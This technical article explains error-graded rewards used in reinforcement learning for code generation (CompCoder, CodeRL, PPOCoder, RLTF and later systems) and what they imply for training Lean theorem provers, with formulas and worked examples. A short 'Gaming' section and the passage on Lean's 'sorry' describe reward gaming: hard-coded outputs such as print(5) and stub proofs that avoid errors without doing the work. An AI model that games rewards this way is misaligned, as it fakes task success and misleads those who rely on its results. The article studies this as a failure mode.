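# Rewards graded by compiler errors in code-generation training, and what they teach about training theorem provers

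## What is an error-graded reward?

An error-graded reward is a training score for language models that gives failed outputs different values according to the kind, number or place of their errors. From 2022 on, researchers applied such rewards to models that write programs. CompCoder (2022) used a score that depended only on whether a program compiled. CodeRL (2022), PPOCoder and RLTF (both 2023) also distinguished a program that crashed from one that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. The idea has since spread to automated theorem proving, where a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language and a proof checker such as Lean accepts it or reports errors. The checker already prints a message for every failure, so its messages look like ready-made grades. Whether they would work depends on what the earlier systems achieved and on how closely a failed proof resembles a failed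 program.

### Learning from scores

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities. The model writes several outputs for the same problem, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable, and the process repeats with the updated model. The method is attractive because nobody has to supply correct answers, but without them the model can learn only from its own outputs.

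Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) treat each token as an action of the policy and assign the reward only after the last token, when there is a whole program to run.

A raw reward is hard to interpret by itself. If every program for an easy problem earns between 0.8 and 1, then 0.8 is a poor result. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, a reference reward for the same problem, and work with the difference:

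advantage = reward − baseline

Training makes an output more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and an advantage larger in magnitude has a stronger effect. Le and colleagues' baseline was the reward of the program that the model writes when it picks the most probable token at every step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a standard algorithm for rewards that a machine can verify.

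Repeated updates can move the policy far from the model that training started with, and its output may get worse in ways the reward does not measure. A common restraint is the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes a penalty of this type for each token as β × log(new probability / old probability), where β sets the strength. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.25, the new one gives it 0.5, and β is 0.1, the deduction is about 0.07.

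### Four ways for a program to end

Suppose a program must read two integers, one per line, and print their sum. In one test, the inputs are 2 and 3 and the correct output is 5. The following program lacks a closing parenthesis, so Python stops before executing any of it.

```python
a = int(input())
b = int(input())
print(a + b
```

The next one starts, then crashes. It converts the first input to a number but leaves the second as text, and Python cannot add the two.

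```python
a = int(input())
b = input()
print(a + b)
```

If both inputs stay text, nothing crashes, because between two pieces of text the plus sign means joining. The program prints 23.

```python
a = input()
b = input()
print(a + b)
```

With both conversions in place, the output is 5.

```python
a = int(input())
b = int(input())
print(a + b)
```

Le and colleagues sort programs by whether they fail to compile, hit a runtime error, fail a test, or pass every test. Their four-level reward runs from −1.0 for a compile error to +1.0 for passing every test. A binary reward, by contrast, gives every kind of failure the same value.

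The term "compile error" is a little misleading for Python. A Java compiler checks the whole program before anything runs, and it rejects many grammatically valid programs, such as those that use an undeclared variable. Python checks far less in advance. A compile error in Python mostly means that the interpreter could not parse the text, for example because a bracket is missing. Le and colleagues point out that a single extra space can be enough to cause an indentation error. Python reports an undeclared variable only if execution reaches the line that uses it.

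The outcomes are ranked by how far execution got, not by how much repair a program needs. The program missing a parenthesis is one character short of correct but is in the lowest class. The program that prints 23 ranks above the crashing program, even though it needs two conversions and the crashing program needs only one.

### When every sample fails

If the model writes four programs for a hard problem and all four fail, a binary reward gives each of them 0. The group average and every advantage are then also 0, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. With a binary reward, the baseline of Le and colleagues would lead to the same result if the reference program also failed, because the difference between the two rewards would be 0.

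How often this happens follows from the success rate. If each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G samples has identical rewards with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

*AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write fast code for AMD's graphics processors, gives the example of a 6% success rate with groups of eight. All eight attempts then fail in about 61% of groups, which makes those groups useless for training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with a success rate near zero the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35%, even with 16 attempts at each. The difficulty also occurs with easier material. In a run by Nie and colleagues, a model with nine billion parameters practised on school-level arithmetic problems in groups of four. Every sample failed in 54.75% of the groups, and every sample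 succeeded in another 14.5%.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from training and found that checkpoints performed worse when they had a larger share of problems on which all samples failed (a correlation of −0.86). This fits the diagnosis but does not establish it, since a model that is weak for some other reason will also fail more often.

Grading the failures is meant to restore the missing differences. For illustration, let a program that does not parse earn 0, a crash 0.2, a wrong answer 0.4 and a correct program 1. Four failed samples might then look like this:

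| Outcome | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| does not parse | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.05 |
| wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.25 |

By design, the update now makes a wrong program more probable. Le and colleagues write that their baseline lets the model explore imperfect programs, provided these do better than the reference program. A policy whose programs mostly run should have more chances of finding a correct one, and once it does, the higher reward for correct programs dominates. This assumes that learning to write programs that run is a step towards learning to write correct ones. Where it isn't, the updates make wrong programs more probable without any benefit.

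*AMDKernelVault* reports that giving partial credit for code that compiles raised the usable share of the training signal from near zero to about 44%. This figure comes from a table of qualitative comparisons, so it is probably rough. It also measures only the amount of usable signal, which could still train the model toward the wrong behavior.

There are other ways to avoid the zero advantage when every answer in a group is wrong, because it comes from subtracting the group average as well as from the binary reward. Nie and colleagues replaced the average with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. With groups of four, their model then solved 73.8% of the test problems, against 28.4% with the usual average. Doubling the group size to eight helped even more, raising the usual method to 81.7%, against 85.8% for the fixed reference with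 groups of eight. But neither remedy works well on the hardest problems. Larger groups don't help if the model never succeeds. The fixed reference lowers the probability of all failures alike, and a theorem by Nie and colleagues shows that the average effect is proportional to how fast p, the chance of success, changes with the parameters. That rate tends to be tiny when p is tiny. Error grades can still be used on these problems, since they require only that the failures differ.

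Error-graded rewards leave another part of the sparse-reward problem unsolved. Ye and colleagues object that feedback on a whole program gives the policy no guidance before the final token. A graded reward for the whole program is still one number, and it applies equally to the correct lines and the faulty one.

### Errors from a proof checker

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker. Its users normally write a proof as a series of tactics, which are commands that transform the goals, the statements that still need a proof. According to Lean's reference manual, a tactic either fails or succeeds with some number of new goals, possibly none. When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and a core component called the kernel checks the result.

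The theorem below, a simplified version of one in Lean's tutorial, states that if p is true and q is true, then "p and q" is true. The names `hp` and `hq` stand for the two assumptions.

```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hq
```

The tactic `apply And.intro` splits the goal into two, p and q, and each `exact` closes one of them with the assumption that matches it. Now put the wrong assumption in the last line:

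```lean
theorem both (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
  exact hp
```

Lean rejects this version with a message about the last line:

```
Type mismatch
  hp
has type
  p
but is expected to have type
  q
```

In other words, `hp` is a proof of p, but the goal was q. Without the last line, Lean would have reported "unsolved goals", with q as the remaining goal. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) also lists unknown identifiers and timeouts among Lean's diagnostics, so a designer has plenty of categories to grade.

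Compiler error messages contain much more than the category of error. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, assembled about 260,000 failed proofs, each with its error message, the goal at the point of failure and a corrected proof. Training on these examples raised the share of failed proofs that a small model repaired at the first attempt from 1.1% to 27.4%. That model received the message as text and also had corrected proofs to imitate. An error-graded reward uses the message much more crudely, reducing it to a number without showing the policy the text.

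A tactic that runs without an error doesn't always bring a proof closer to completion. *Interlude*, a textbook chapter on Lean's tactics, includes a worked example in which a step applies an equation in the wrong direction. Lean accepts the step, but the remaining goal is more complicated than the one before.

A special case is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which closes any goal, true or false. The manual of Mathlib, Lean's large mathematical library, describes it as a temporary aid for unfinished work and notes that Lean attaches a warning to every proof that contains it. Lean doesn't count this warning as an error. In the documentation of a Lean tool from the company Axiom Math, the sample response for a file with two uses of `sorry` contains two warnings and no errors. Such a proof, like an empty Python function, is a stub, an output that avoids errors by leaving the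 work undone.

### Gaming

Gaming a reward means raising it without getting closer to doing the task it stands for. Suppose the test with 2 and 3 is the only test for the addition task. The program `print(5)` passes and earns the full reward, whether the reward is binary or graded, even though it cannot add. The term "gaming" doesn't imply that the model intends to cheat. The algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable, so if `print(5)` is sampled, the update reinforces it just as it would a real solution.

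Among failed programs, it is harder to distinguish real progress from other gains in reward. A policy can raise its reward by no longer dropping parentheses, which also brings it closer to the task, but it may gain the same amount by drifting towards short, nearly empty programs that have little in them to go wrong. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, so someone has to read the programs or count the correct ones to tell them apart.

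## How did CompCoder, CodeRL and PPOCoder score a program from its errors?

All three systems start from a language model pretrained on human-written code. The model writes programs for practice problems, and the training procedure converts the compiler's or interpreter's response into a numerical score. The systems differ in how many outcomes they distinguish and in how they distribute that score across the program's tokens.

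### CompCoder: a reward for compiling

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, aimed to make models write code that compiles. They started with CodeGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained further on source code. In the main task, they cut the last 25 to 45 tokens from Python functions and had the model write a new ending. In a second task, the model wrote a whole function from a description. They used a standard Python module as the compiler, so "compiles" here means roughly that Python can parse the text.

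After ordinary supervised training on the task, reinforcement learning began with this reward:

reward = (+1 or −1) − β × log(π / ρ)

The first term is +1 if the code compiles and −1 if it doesn't. The second is the KL penalty, where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the completion and ρ is the probability under a reference model, initially the supervised model. The penalty covers the whole completion, so it adds up over the tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and each of 25 tokens is twice as probable under the current policy as under the reference model. The penalty is then 25 × 0.1 × log 2, or about 1.73, and a completion that compiles gets a total reward of −0.73.

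On the addition task from the previous section, the program without its closing parenthesis would receive −1 before the penalty. The crashing program, the program that prints 23 and the correct one would all receive +1, and so would a blank file, as Wang and colleagues noticed. The reward is binary if the goal is code that compiles, but if the goal is a correct program, it only separates compile errors from all other outcomes, including success.

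Wang and colleagues updated the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a batch of samples can change the policy. PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no additional gain.

The reinforcement stage alternates with a stage that trains a discriminator, a small network that predicts whether a program compiles. The discriminator sits on top of the policy network and reads the policy's internal state at the end of the program. For each problem, the policy generates five candidate completions, the compiler labels them, and the discriminator learns to predict the labels. Because the two networks are joined, this training also changes the policy's parameters. Supervised training on the original endings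 runs alongside it, partly to keep the KL penalty within a small range. To keep the reinforcement stage stable, Wang and colleagues used only a random 5% of the training data in each round.

CompCoder still uses its discriminator after training. The policy generates several candidates, and CompCoder returns the one the discriminator rates most likely to compile. CompCoder's high compile rates therefore come partly from this selection and not only from the reward.

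Wang and colleagues acknowledged that compilable code can still be wrong, and named unit tests as the next step. Le and colleagues used unit tests in CodeRL the same year.

### CodeRL's four levels

Le and colleagues ran every sampled program on the unit tests for its problem and assigned one of four rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| compile error | −1.0 |
| runtime error | −0.6 |
| runs, but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
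| passes every test | +1.0 |

They describe this scale as heuristic. Their training problems came from APPS, which has 10,000 problems from coding websites and about 21 tests per problem. A program receives −0.3 whether it passes 20 of 21 tests or none.

The ranking can also put a better program below a worse one. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, a program computes the greatest common divisor of two factorials. Its method is correct but slow, and it runs out of time on very large inputs, which they describe as a runtime error. On their scale it would earn −0.6, less than a fast program that prints wrong answers because it solves the wrong problem.

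CodeRL subtracts a baseline from each program's reward. The baseline is the reward of the greedy program, which is built by choosing the most probable token at each step. Adding the same constant to all four rewards would therefore change nothing, so only the gaps between them matter. The reward rises by 0.4 from a compile error to a runtime error, by 0.3 from a runtime error to a wrong answer, and by 1.3 from a wrong answer to a correct program. The last gap is 65% of the full range.

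Without the baseline, every failed program would have a negative score, and training on it would lower its probability. With the baseline, a wrong answer has an advantage of +0.7 if the greedy program doesn't compile and +0.3 if it crashes. But once the greedy program runs and prints a wrong answer, only a correct program can have a positive advantage. Another wrong answer gets 0, a crash −0.3 and a compile error −0.7, so the error grades only discourage worse failures. If the model never finds a correct program, the four reward levels are no more help than a binary reward in choosing between two wrong answers.

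### The critic and the update formula

In the method described so far, every token in a program gets the same advantage, which Le and colleagues considered too coarse. They added a critic, a second and smaller language model that takes the problem description and a program and predicts which of the four outcomes the program will have. They trained it on programs labelled by running the tests and on the human-written solutions, which were always labelled "passed".

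CodeRL's critic computes a vector of numbers for each token in the program. During its own training, the critic merges these vectors by keeping the largest value in each position, and predicts the program's outcome from the merged vector. For the policy update, CodeRL skips the merging and applies the critic's final layer to each token's vector separately. This gives each token four probabilities, one per possible outcome, and the update uses the probability of the program's actual outcome.

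The gradient formula combines these pieces:

∇L ≈ −E[ (r(Wˢ) − r(Wᵇ)) × Σₜ q(wₜ) × ∇ log p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁, D) ]

- L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Its gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. This cancels the minus sign on the right.
- E is the average over programs Wˢ sampled from the policy. In practice, each step approximates the average with a single sample.
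- r(Wˢ) − r(Wᵇ) is the advantage, the sampled program's reward minus the greedy program's reward.
- Σₜ adds up the contributions of all the tokens, from the first to the last.
- q(wₜ) is the critic's probability, at token wₜ, for the outcome that the whole program had. It lies between 0 and 1.
- p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁, D) is the probability that the policy gives to this token after the problem description D and the earlier tokens. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest.

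The advantage alone determines whether the tokens become more or less probable, because q is never negative. The critic affects only how much each token's probability changes.

Before reinforcement learning, CodeRL trained the policy on the human-written solutions with ordinary supervised learning for up to ten epochs (passes through the data). It then froze the resulting model and sampled programs from it to train the critic. The paper's overview describes training the policy on these same samples, although the formula uses fresh programs from the current policy. Reusing the earlier samples means the tests need to run on each program only once, but those samples contain the frozen model's mistakes, which the policy may no longer make.

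Le and colleagues also kept the supervised loss during reinforcement learning, with the same weight as the reinforcement loss. Each update therefore used the formula above and also trained the model towards a known correct solution. Their main model got worse when they used the reinforcement loss alone.

CodeRL also uses error information after training. When all of the model's programs for a new problem fail the example tests, another critic, which predicts only pass or fail, picks the most promising ones. A separate model then tries to repair them, given the type of error. This repair step isn't part of the reward, but some of CodeRL's published scores include it.

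### A crashing program, step by step

Suppose the sampled program is the crashing one from the previous section:

```python
a = int(input())
b = input()
print(a + b)
```

The crashing program's reward is −0.6. If the greedy program is the one without its closing parenthesis, the baseline is −1.0 and the advantage is +0.4. Suppose the critic's probability of a runtime error is 0.3 on the first line, 0.5 on the second and 0.8 on the third. Multiplying these by the advantage gives coefficients of 0.12, 0.20 and 0.32. All three are positive, so the update makes every line of the crashing program more probable, including the second, which is missing the conversion.

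To see how large the effect is, consider the moment after the model has written `b = `. Suppose it has two options, `input()` and `int(input())`, each a single token with a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that the update acts directly on the two scores from which the model computes these probabilities, with a step size of 1. (Real steps are much smaller and change parameters that all tokens share.) The probability of the faulty option then depends on what the greedy program did:

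| Greedy program | Advantage of the crashing program | Coefficient for `input()` | New probability of `input()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| does not compile | +0.4 | +0.20 | 0.55 |
| crashes | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| wrong answer | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.46 |
| correct | −1.6 | −0.80 | 0.31 |

The first row shows an odd property of the critic's weights, which measure how strongly each token indicates the failure that occurred. This is useful when the advantage is negative, because the update most strongly discourages the tokens most closely associated with the failure. But when a failed program scores above its baseline, the same weights cause the update to reinforce those tokens most.

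The supervised loss counteracts this. If the human-written solution also starts with `a = int(input())` but continues with `b = int(input())`, the supervised loss raises the probability of the conversion with a coefficient of 1, against 0.20 for the faulty option. In the example from the first row, the two losses together would lower the probability of the fault from 0.50 to 0.31 instead of raising it to 0.55. But this correction is direct only while the sampled program and the human-written solution are identical up to that token. If the sample solves the problem differently, the human-written solution does little to correct the error.

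Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, raise two other objections to the critic. The critic stays frozen while the policy changes, so its predictions may stop fitting the programs the policy writes. It also learns from whole programs but then has to score single tokens. In their preliminary experiments, such token scores often made training worse. Le and colleagues, however, got better results with the critic than with equal weights for all tokens. The two teams used different models and training problems, so both findings may be right, and together they suggest that the critic's benefit depends on the setting.

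### PPOCoder: comparing structure with a reference program

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the four levels for APPS, which has unit tests. They also trained models to complete Python functions and to translate programs between six languages. They had no tests for these tasks, so they gave +1 to code that compiled and −1 to code that didn't, as in CompCoder.

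PPOCoder treats this signal as too sparse by itself, because it arrives only at the end of a program and takes few values. It therefore also compares the program in two ways with a reference program known to work.

The first comparison concerns syntax. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, in which every expression branches into its parts. In `print(a + b)`, for instance, the call to `print` contains an addition, which contains `a` and `b`. Any part of the tree together with everything below it is a subtree. The score is the share of the reference program's subtrees that also occur in the sampled program:

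syntax match = matched subtrees / subtrees in the reference

The second comparison concerns data flow, meaning which variables supply the values of which others. PPOCoder draws a graph with variables as nodes and an edge wherever a value passes from one to another, then counts matches in the same way:

data-flow match = matched edges / edges in the reference

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The reward at the last token is

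compiler score + syntax match + data-flow match − β × KL term

and at every earlier token it is only the KL deduction. Shojaee and colleagues set β between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on the task.

Programs at the same one of the four levels can get different matching scores. If a program lacks only one parenthesis, PPOCoder's parser can still build most of a tree from it, so the program can get much of the credit for structure. The scores therefore roughly indicate how much of a program needs repair, at least if the reference solves the problem in the same way.

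If it doesn't, the matching scores can reverse the ranking of right and wrong. Take the correct addition program as the reference, and suppose that the policy writes a copy of it with `print(a - b)` in the last line. For the inputs 2 and 3, this prints −1, so the compiler score is −0.3. The variables are connected exactly as in the reference, which gives a data-flow match of 1. If 80% of the subtrees match, the total is 1.5 before the KL deduction. Now compare a program that adds up all the lines of input without naming any variables:

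```python
print(sum(map(int, open(0))))
```

The correct program passes the test and earns +1, but it shares no data flow with the reference and hardly any syntax. Its total is about 1, well below the wrong program's, because the two matching scores can together add up to 2 points. That equals the full gap between a compile error and a correct program on the four-level scale.

PPOCoder also has a component called a critic, but it does something different from CodeRL's. It estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The general formula for the advantage includes a discount for later rewards, which Shojaee and colleagues switched off in their experiments. The intermediate estimates then cancel out, leaving

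advantage at token t = reward from t onwards − estimate before t

Suppose the estimate at the start of the subtraction program was 1.0. Leaving the KL deductions aside, the program's reward of 1.5 gives the first token an advantage of +0.5. If the estimate rises to 2.5 after the model writes `print(a`, because the program so far looks correct, the next token, the minus sign, has an advantage of −1.0. The update then makes the minus sign less probable and the good beginning more probable. With accurate estimates, PPOCoder can therefore treat a wrong token differently from the correct ones before it, which CodeRL can't do because its advantage has the same sign throughout a program. PPOCoder's pseudocode shows a shorter version of the advantage calculation, which uses only the reward at the current token and the change in the estimate from that token to the next.

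PPOCoder also differs from CodeRL in dropping the supervised loss during reinforcement learning. Shojaee and colleagues argue that this loss leads the model to memorise the training solutions, and they rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. Like the other two systems, though, PPOCoder does not learn from the compiler and the tests alone, because its matching scores reward similarity to human-written programs.

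### Later versions of the scale

Gorinski and colleagues trained a model with CodeRL's method for comparison, but replaced the four levels in their own system. They wanted a partly correct program to earn more than one that fails completely, and used a pass-rate reward:

reward = 50 × √(tests passed / all tests)

Code that doesn't compile gets −10, and a KL penalty also applies. Code that compiles gets 50 times the square root of the fraction of tests it passes, so with three tests, passing none, one, two or all three gives 0, 28.9, 40.8 or 50. The first passed test therefore adds more than the other two together, whereas most of CodeRL's reward range lies in the final step to a correct program. Compile errors are the only errors with their own reward level, and a program that crashes on every test gets the same 0 as one that answers every test wrongly.

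In *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present MPLSandbox, a tool that runs model-written programs in an isolated environment and returns results in the same format for eight languages. They used its compiler feedback to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO, sampling 16 programs per problem. In their sample report, a program that passes all its tests gets a reward of 1.0, but users can define their own rule for turning feedback into numbers.

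Such a rule needs care when it covers several languages, because it can score the same error differently in each. On the four-level scale, a program that uses an undeclared variable gets −1.0 in Java. In Python it gets −0.6, or no penalty for the error if no test runs that line.

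## How did RLTF penalise particular lines and kinds of error?

When a Python program crashes, the error message gives the line where execution stopped. CodeRL and PPOCoder don't use that line number and rely on a learned critic instead. *RLTF* (Reinforcement Learning from Unit Test Feedback; Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) puts the line number into the reward, so that a crash penalises the reported line more than the rest of the program. It also gives credit for partly correct programs and trains only on programs that the policy wrote recently.

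### A buffer of recent programs

A policy trained on samples collected in advance learns from an older model's mistakes. RLTF therefore runs two copies of the policy with the same parameters. One copy writes programs, runs them on the unit tests and stores each program in a buffer with its problem and test results. The other copy trains on the buffer.

The buffer is a queue that holds 6,400 programs. The starting model fills it before training begins, and new programs replace the oldest every 50 training steps. Half of the steps are supervised training on human-written solutions, and the other half are reinforcement learning. With a batch of 32 programs on each of eight graphics processors, 25 reinforcement steps use 6,400 programs, enough to fill the buffer. The samples still lag a little behind the policy, but far less than a fixed collection would.

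Generating fresh samples takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues trained on one machine for about 24 hours and needed three more of the same kind to write programs. They also had to repair the test code that came with APPS. Some generated programs caused a segmentation fault, a crash that Python's error handling cannot catch, and a single one could halt the whole sampling process. They fixed this by running every test in a separate process.

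### One formula, three rewards

All three of RLTF's rewards enter training through the same formula:

L = −R × Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁…wₜ₋₁, D), with t running from S to E

R is the reward, and S and E are the positions of the first and last tokens it applies to. Every token in that range has the same coefficient. The formula does not include CodeRL's critic weights, although Liu and colleagues say their framework includes a critic.

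The first reward, which Liu and colleagues call coarse, applies to the whole program and follows CodeRL's four-level reward. The printed formula repeats CodeRL's values for the top three levels but gives no value for syntax errors. The missing value is most likely −1.0, because Liu and colleagues say they use CodeRL's setting, and they developed their released code from CodeRL's. Li, He and colleagues (2024) also print −1.0 for a syntax error in *FALCON*, a later system that copies RLTF's notation.

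RLTF takes its baseline from the best program that the policy has written so far for the same problem, whereas CodeRL uses the greedy program. RLTF's baseline therefore never falls, and once the policy has solved a problem, it stays at +1.0. Another correct program then has an advantage of 0, and every failure has a negative advantage. From then on, only the supervised loss makes correct solutions to that problem more probable.

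### Which errors cost a line and which cost a program

The second reward, called fine-grained, is −0.3 for most errors and 0 for a few. The kind of error mainly determines which tokens pay:

| Python error | Penalised tokens |
|---|---|
| index out of range, wrong type, invalid value, undefined name, missing dictionary key, failed import, division by zero, no input left to read | reported line |
| syntax error | reported line, or the whole program if the length limit cut it off |
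| timeout, too many nested function calls | whole program |
| wrong indentation, incomplete triple quotes | none |
| any other error | reported line |

Liu and colleagues reason that an undefined variable is a local fault, and that correcting the line will stop the error from recurring. A timeout or runaway recursion usually comes from the program's overall logic, so they want the model to reconsider the whole program. The size of the penalty seems to matter little, since each value they tried from −0.1 to −0.5 gave slightly better results than no penalty.

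Taken literally, the printed formula also deducts 0.3 from correct programs, because it applies the deduction to everything outside the ignored class. But Liu and colleagues elsewhere describe this reward as feedback for programs with errors, so they presumably did not apply it to programs that ran to the end.

A single line is a small part of most programs. At −0.3 per token, its penalty would be slight compared with a reward that covers every token. RLTF therefore multiplies the fine-grained loss by a weight:

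α = T / (E − S)

α is T/(E − S), where T is the length of the program and E − S is the length of the penalised part. In a 200-token program with a 10-token faulty line, α is 20. Each token in the line has a coefficient of 20 × (−0.3) = −6, so the ten tokens total −60, the same as −0.3 on each of the 200 tokens. If the penalty covers the whole program, α is 1.

As a side effect, the weight makes the penalty for a line depend on how much text surrounds it. In a 400-token program, the same line would get −12 per token. These penalties are large compared with the rewards for success. A token in a correct program can get at most 3.3 from RLTF's other two rewards, which happens when no earlier program for the problem compiled.

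The fine-grained loss also has no baseline, because Liu and colleagues found one hard to define. It can therefore only make tokens less probable. Their total loss has no KL penalty either, and they rely on the supervised loss to keep training stable.

### Credit for partly correct programs

RLTF's third reward, called adaptive, is a pass-rate reward:

reward = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / tests run)

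It starts at the four-level reward's value for a wrong answer and ends at its value for a correct program. A problem with 20 tests shows how it combines with the coarse reward:

| Tests passed | Coarse | Adaptive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 10 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 19 | −0.3 | 0.935 | 0.635 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Each of the first 19 tests passed adds 0.065 to the sum, and the last adds 1.365, 21 times as much. The combination therefore strongly favours complete solutions but also distinguishes between wrong answers, which the four-level reward cannot do. If the best program so far passes 10 tests and a new one passes 12, the coarse advantage is 0, but the adaptive advantage is +0.13. However, the formula counts only passed tests, so a program that always prints the same answer earns credit wherever that answer is right.

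### When the message points to the wrong line

The line-level penalty assumes that the reported line is the faulty one. In the crashing addition program, it isn't:

```python
a = int(input())
b = input()
print(a + b)
```

Python reports a type error in the third line, but the missing conversion is in the second. Suppose the program has 20 tokens, six of them in the third line. Then α is 20/6, and the fine-grained reward gives each token in that line a coefficient of −1.0. The coarse and adaptive rewards add the same amount to every token, depending on the best earlier program:

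| Best program so far | First two lines | Third line |
|---|---|---|
| does not compile | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| crashes | 0 | −1.0 |
| wrong answer, no test passed | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| correct | −2.9 | −3.9 |

In every row, the update favours the line with the missing conversion over `print(a + b)`, even though `print(a + b)` is identical to the last line of the correct program. In the first row, the update even makes the faulty line more probable. As in CodeRL, supervised training on a human-written solution works against this.

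Penalising the third line is still reasonable, because after `b = input()` the policy can fix the program by writing `print(a + int(b))`. The policy assigns each token a probability given the text before it, so the penalty makes `print(a + b)` less probable after that line. But the penalty falls as heavily on `print(` as on the unconverted `b`, and the parameters it changes also affect programs in which `b` is already a number.

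How often the reported line is the faulty one depends on the kind of error. For a misspelled variable, the reported line is usually the one to correct. If a program calls `math.sqrt` without importing the `math` module, Python reports the line with the call, but the fix is to add the import at the top. For an unclosed bracket, Python versions before 3.10 often reported the line after it. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the penalised line was the one that needed changing. Their results improved when they added this reward, so the line numbers may be right often enough to help, but an extra penalty for crashing could also explain part of the gain.

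Python reports no line number when a program runs but prints a wrong answer. Later work tried to locate such faults with a process reward model, a second model that scores each line of a program. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (2024) added one to reinforcement learning from unit tests, so that every line gets feedback on whether it is correct. Ye and colleagues built the training data for their version by having a teacher model rewrite single lines of a program, either changing what the line does or trying to preserve it. Unit tests then determined whether each result counted as a positive or a negative example. The tests in MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, covered too few cases to label the programs reliably, so they had to add more. Line scores of this kind need no error message, but they are a learned model's estimates, whereas a line number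 from Python records where execution stopped.

### Ignored errors and other languages

RLTF's fine-grained reward skips indentation errors and incomplete triple quotes because they have many possible causes and the error message doesn't locate them reliably. Either error still stops the entire Python program from running, and Liu and colleagues call the exemption temporary.

Whether exempting indentation errors from the fine-grained penalty matters depends on the value missing from the coarse formula. Suppose syntax errors get −1.0 there and indentation errors count among them, as they do in Python itself. The coarse and fine-grained rewards, averaged over all tokens and before any baseline, then add up to −1.3 for an ordinary syntax error, −1.0 for an indentation error and −0.9 for a typical crash. Bad indentation would still be penalised heavily, though somewhat less than a missing bracket.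 If the coarse reward skipped syntax errors, only the adaptive reward would penalise bad indentation, and only if an earlier program had passed at least one test.

RLTF's table of errors is also specific to Python. Java, for example, has no indentation errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-made categories make the method hard to transfer to other programming languages, and they propose automating the classification. A table for Lean would also need new decisions. The error "unsolved goals" means that something is missing from a proof, and it is not obvious which existing line to penalise for that.

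Li and colleagues automated part of the weighting in FALCON. Their system stores past errors by type, along with the lines where they occurred, and adds this penalty:

penalty = −Σ (number of current errors of a type × that type's share of past errors)

If type errors made up 40% of the stored errors, a new type error would receive a penalty of 0.4, while an error of a kind that made up 5% would receive 0.05. The policy is penalised most for its most common mistakes, and nobody has to set each penalty by hand, though the kinds of error still come from the programming language.

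### The pass-rate formula in later systems

The adaptive reward is easier to reuse than the table because it needs only a count of passed tests. Li and colleagues used it unchanged alongside the four-level reward, and added an evaluation model's scores for coding style and complexity.

Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, used the formula differently. Their subject was how to divide credit among tokens. They grouped neighbouring tokens into units called macro actions and calculated one advantage for each unit. For training on APPS, they merged the pass-rate formula and the error levels into a single reward:

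| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| compile error | −1.0 |
| runtime error | −0.6 |
| compiles | −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / tests run) |

Chai and colleagues argue that a reward based only on "accepted" or "wrong answer" is too restrictive, because code that passes some tests should also get a positive signal. With 20 tests, their reward becomes positive once the code passes five.

The categories overlap, since a program that crashes in Python has normally compiled. If a program passes 19 tests and crashes on the twentieth, it gets −0.6 under the second row and 0.935 under the third, and it's unclear from the formula which row takes precedence. The paper elsewhere gives pass@1 as the reward for code, which would be binary for a single program, so there is some doubt about which reward the policy was trained on.

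Merging the levels also removes the large increase in reward that RLTF's coarse reward gives for passing the last test. In Chai and colleagues' version, going from 19 to 20 passed tests adds 0.065, no more than the first passed test does. A policy that fails only one difficult test therefore gains little reward by learning to pass it. Their experiments don't show whether this weakened training, because the macro-action and ordinary PPO runs used the same reward.

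## Did grading by error produce more correct programs?

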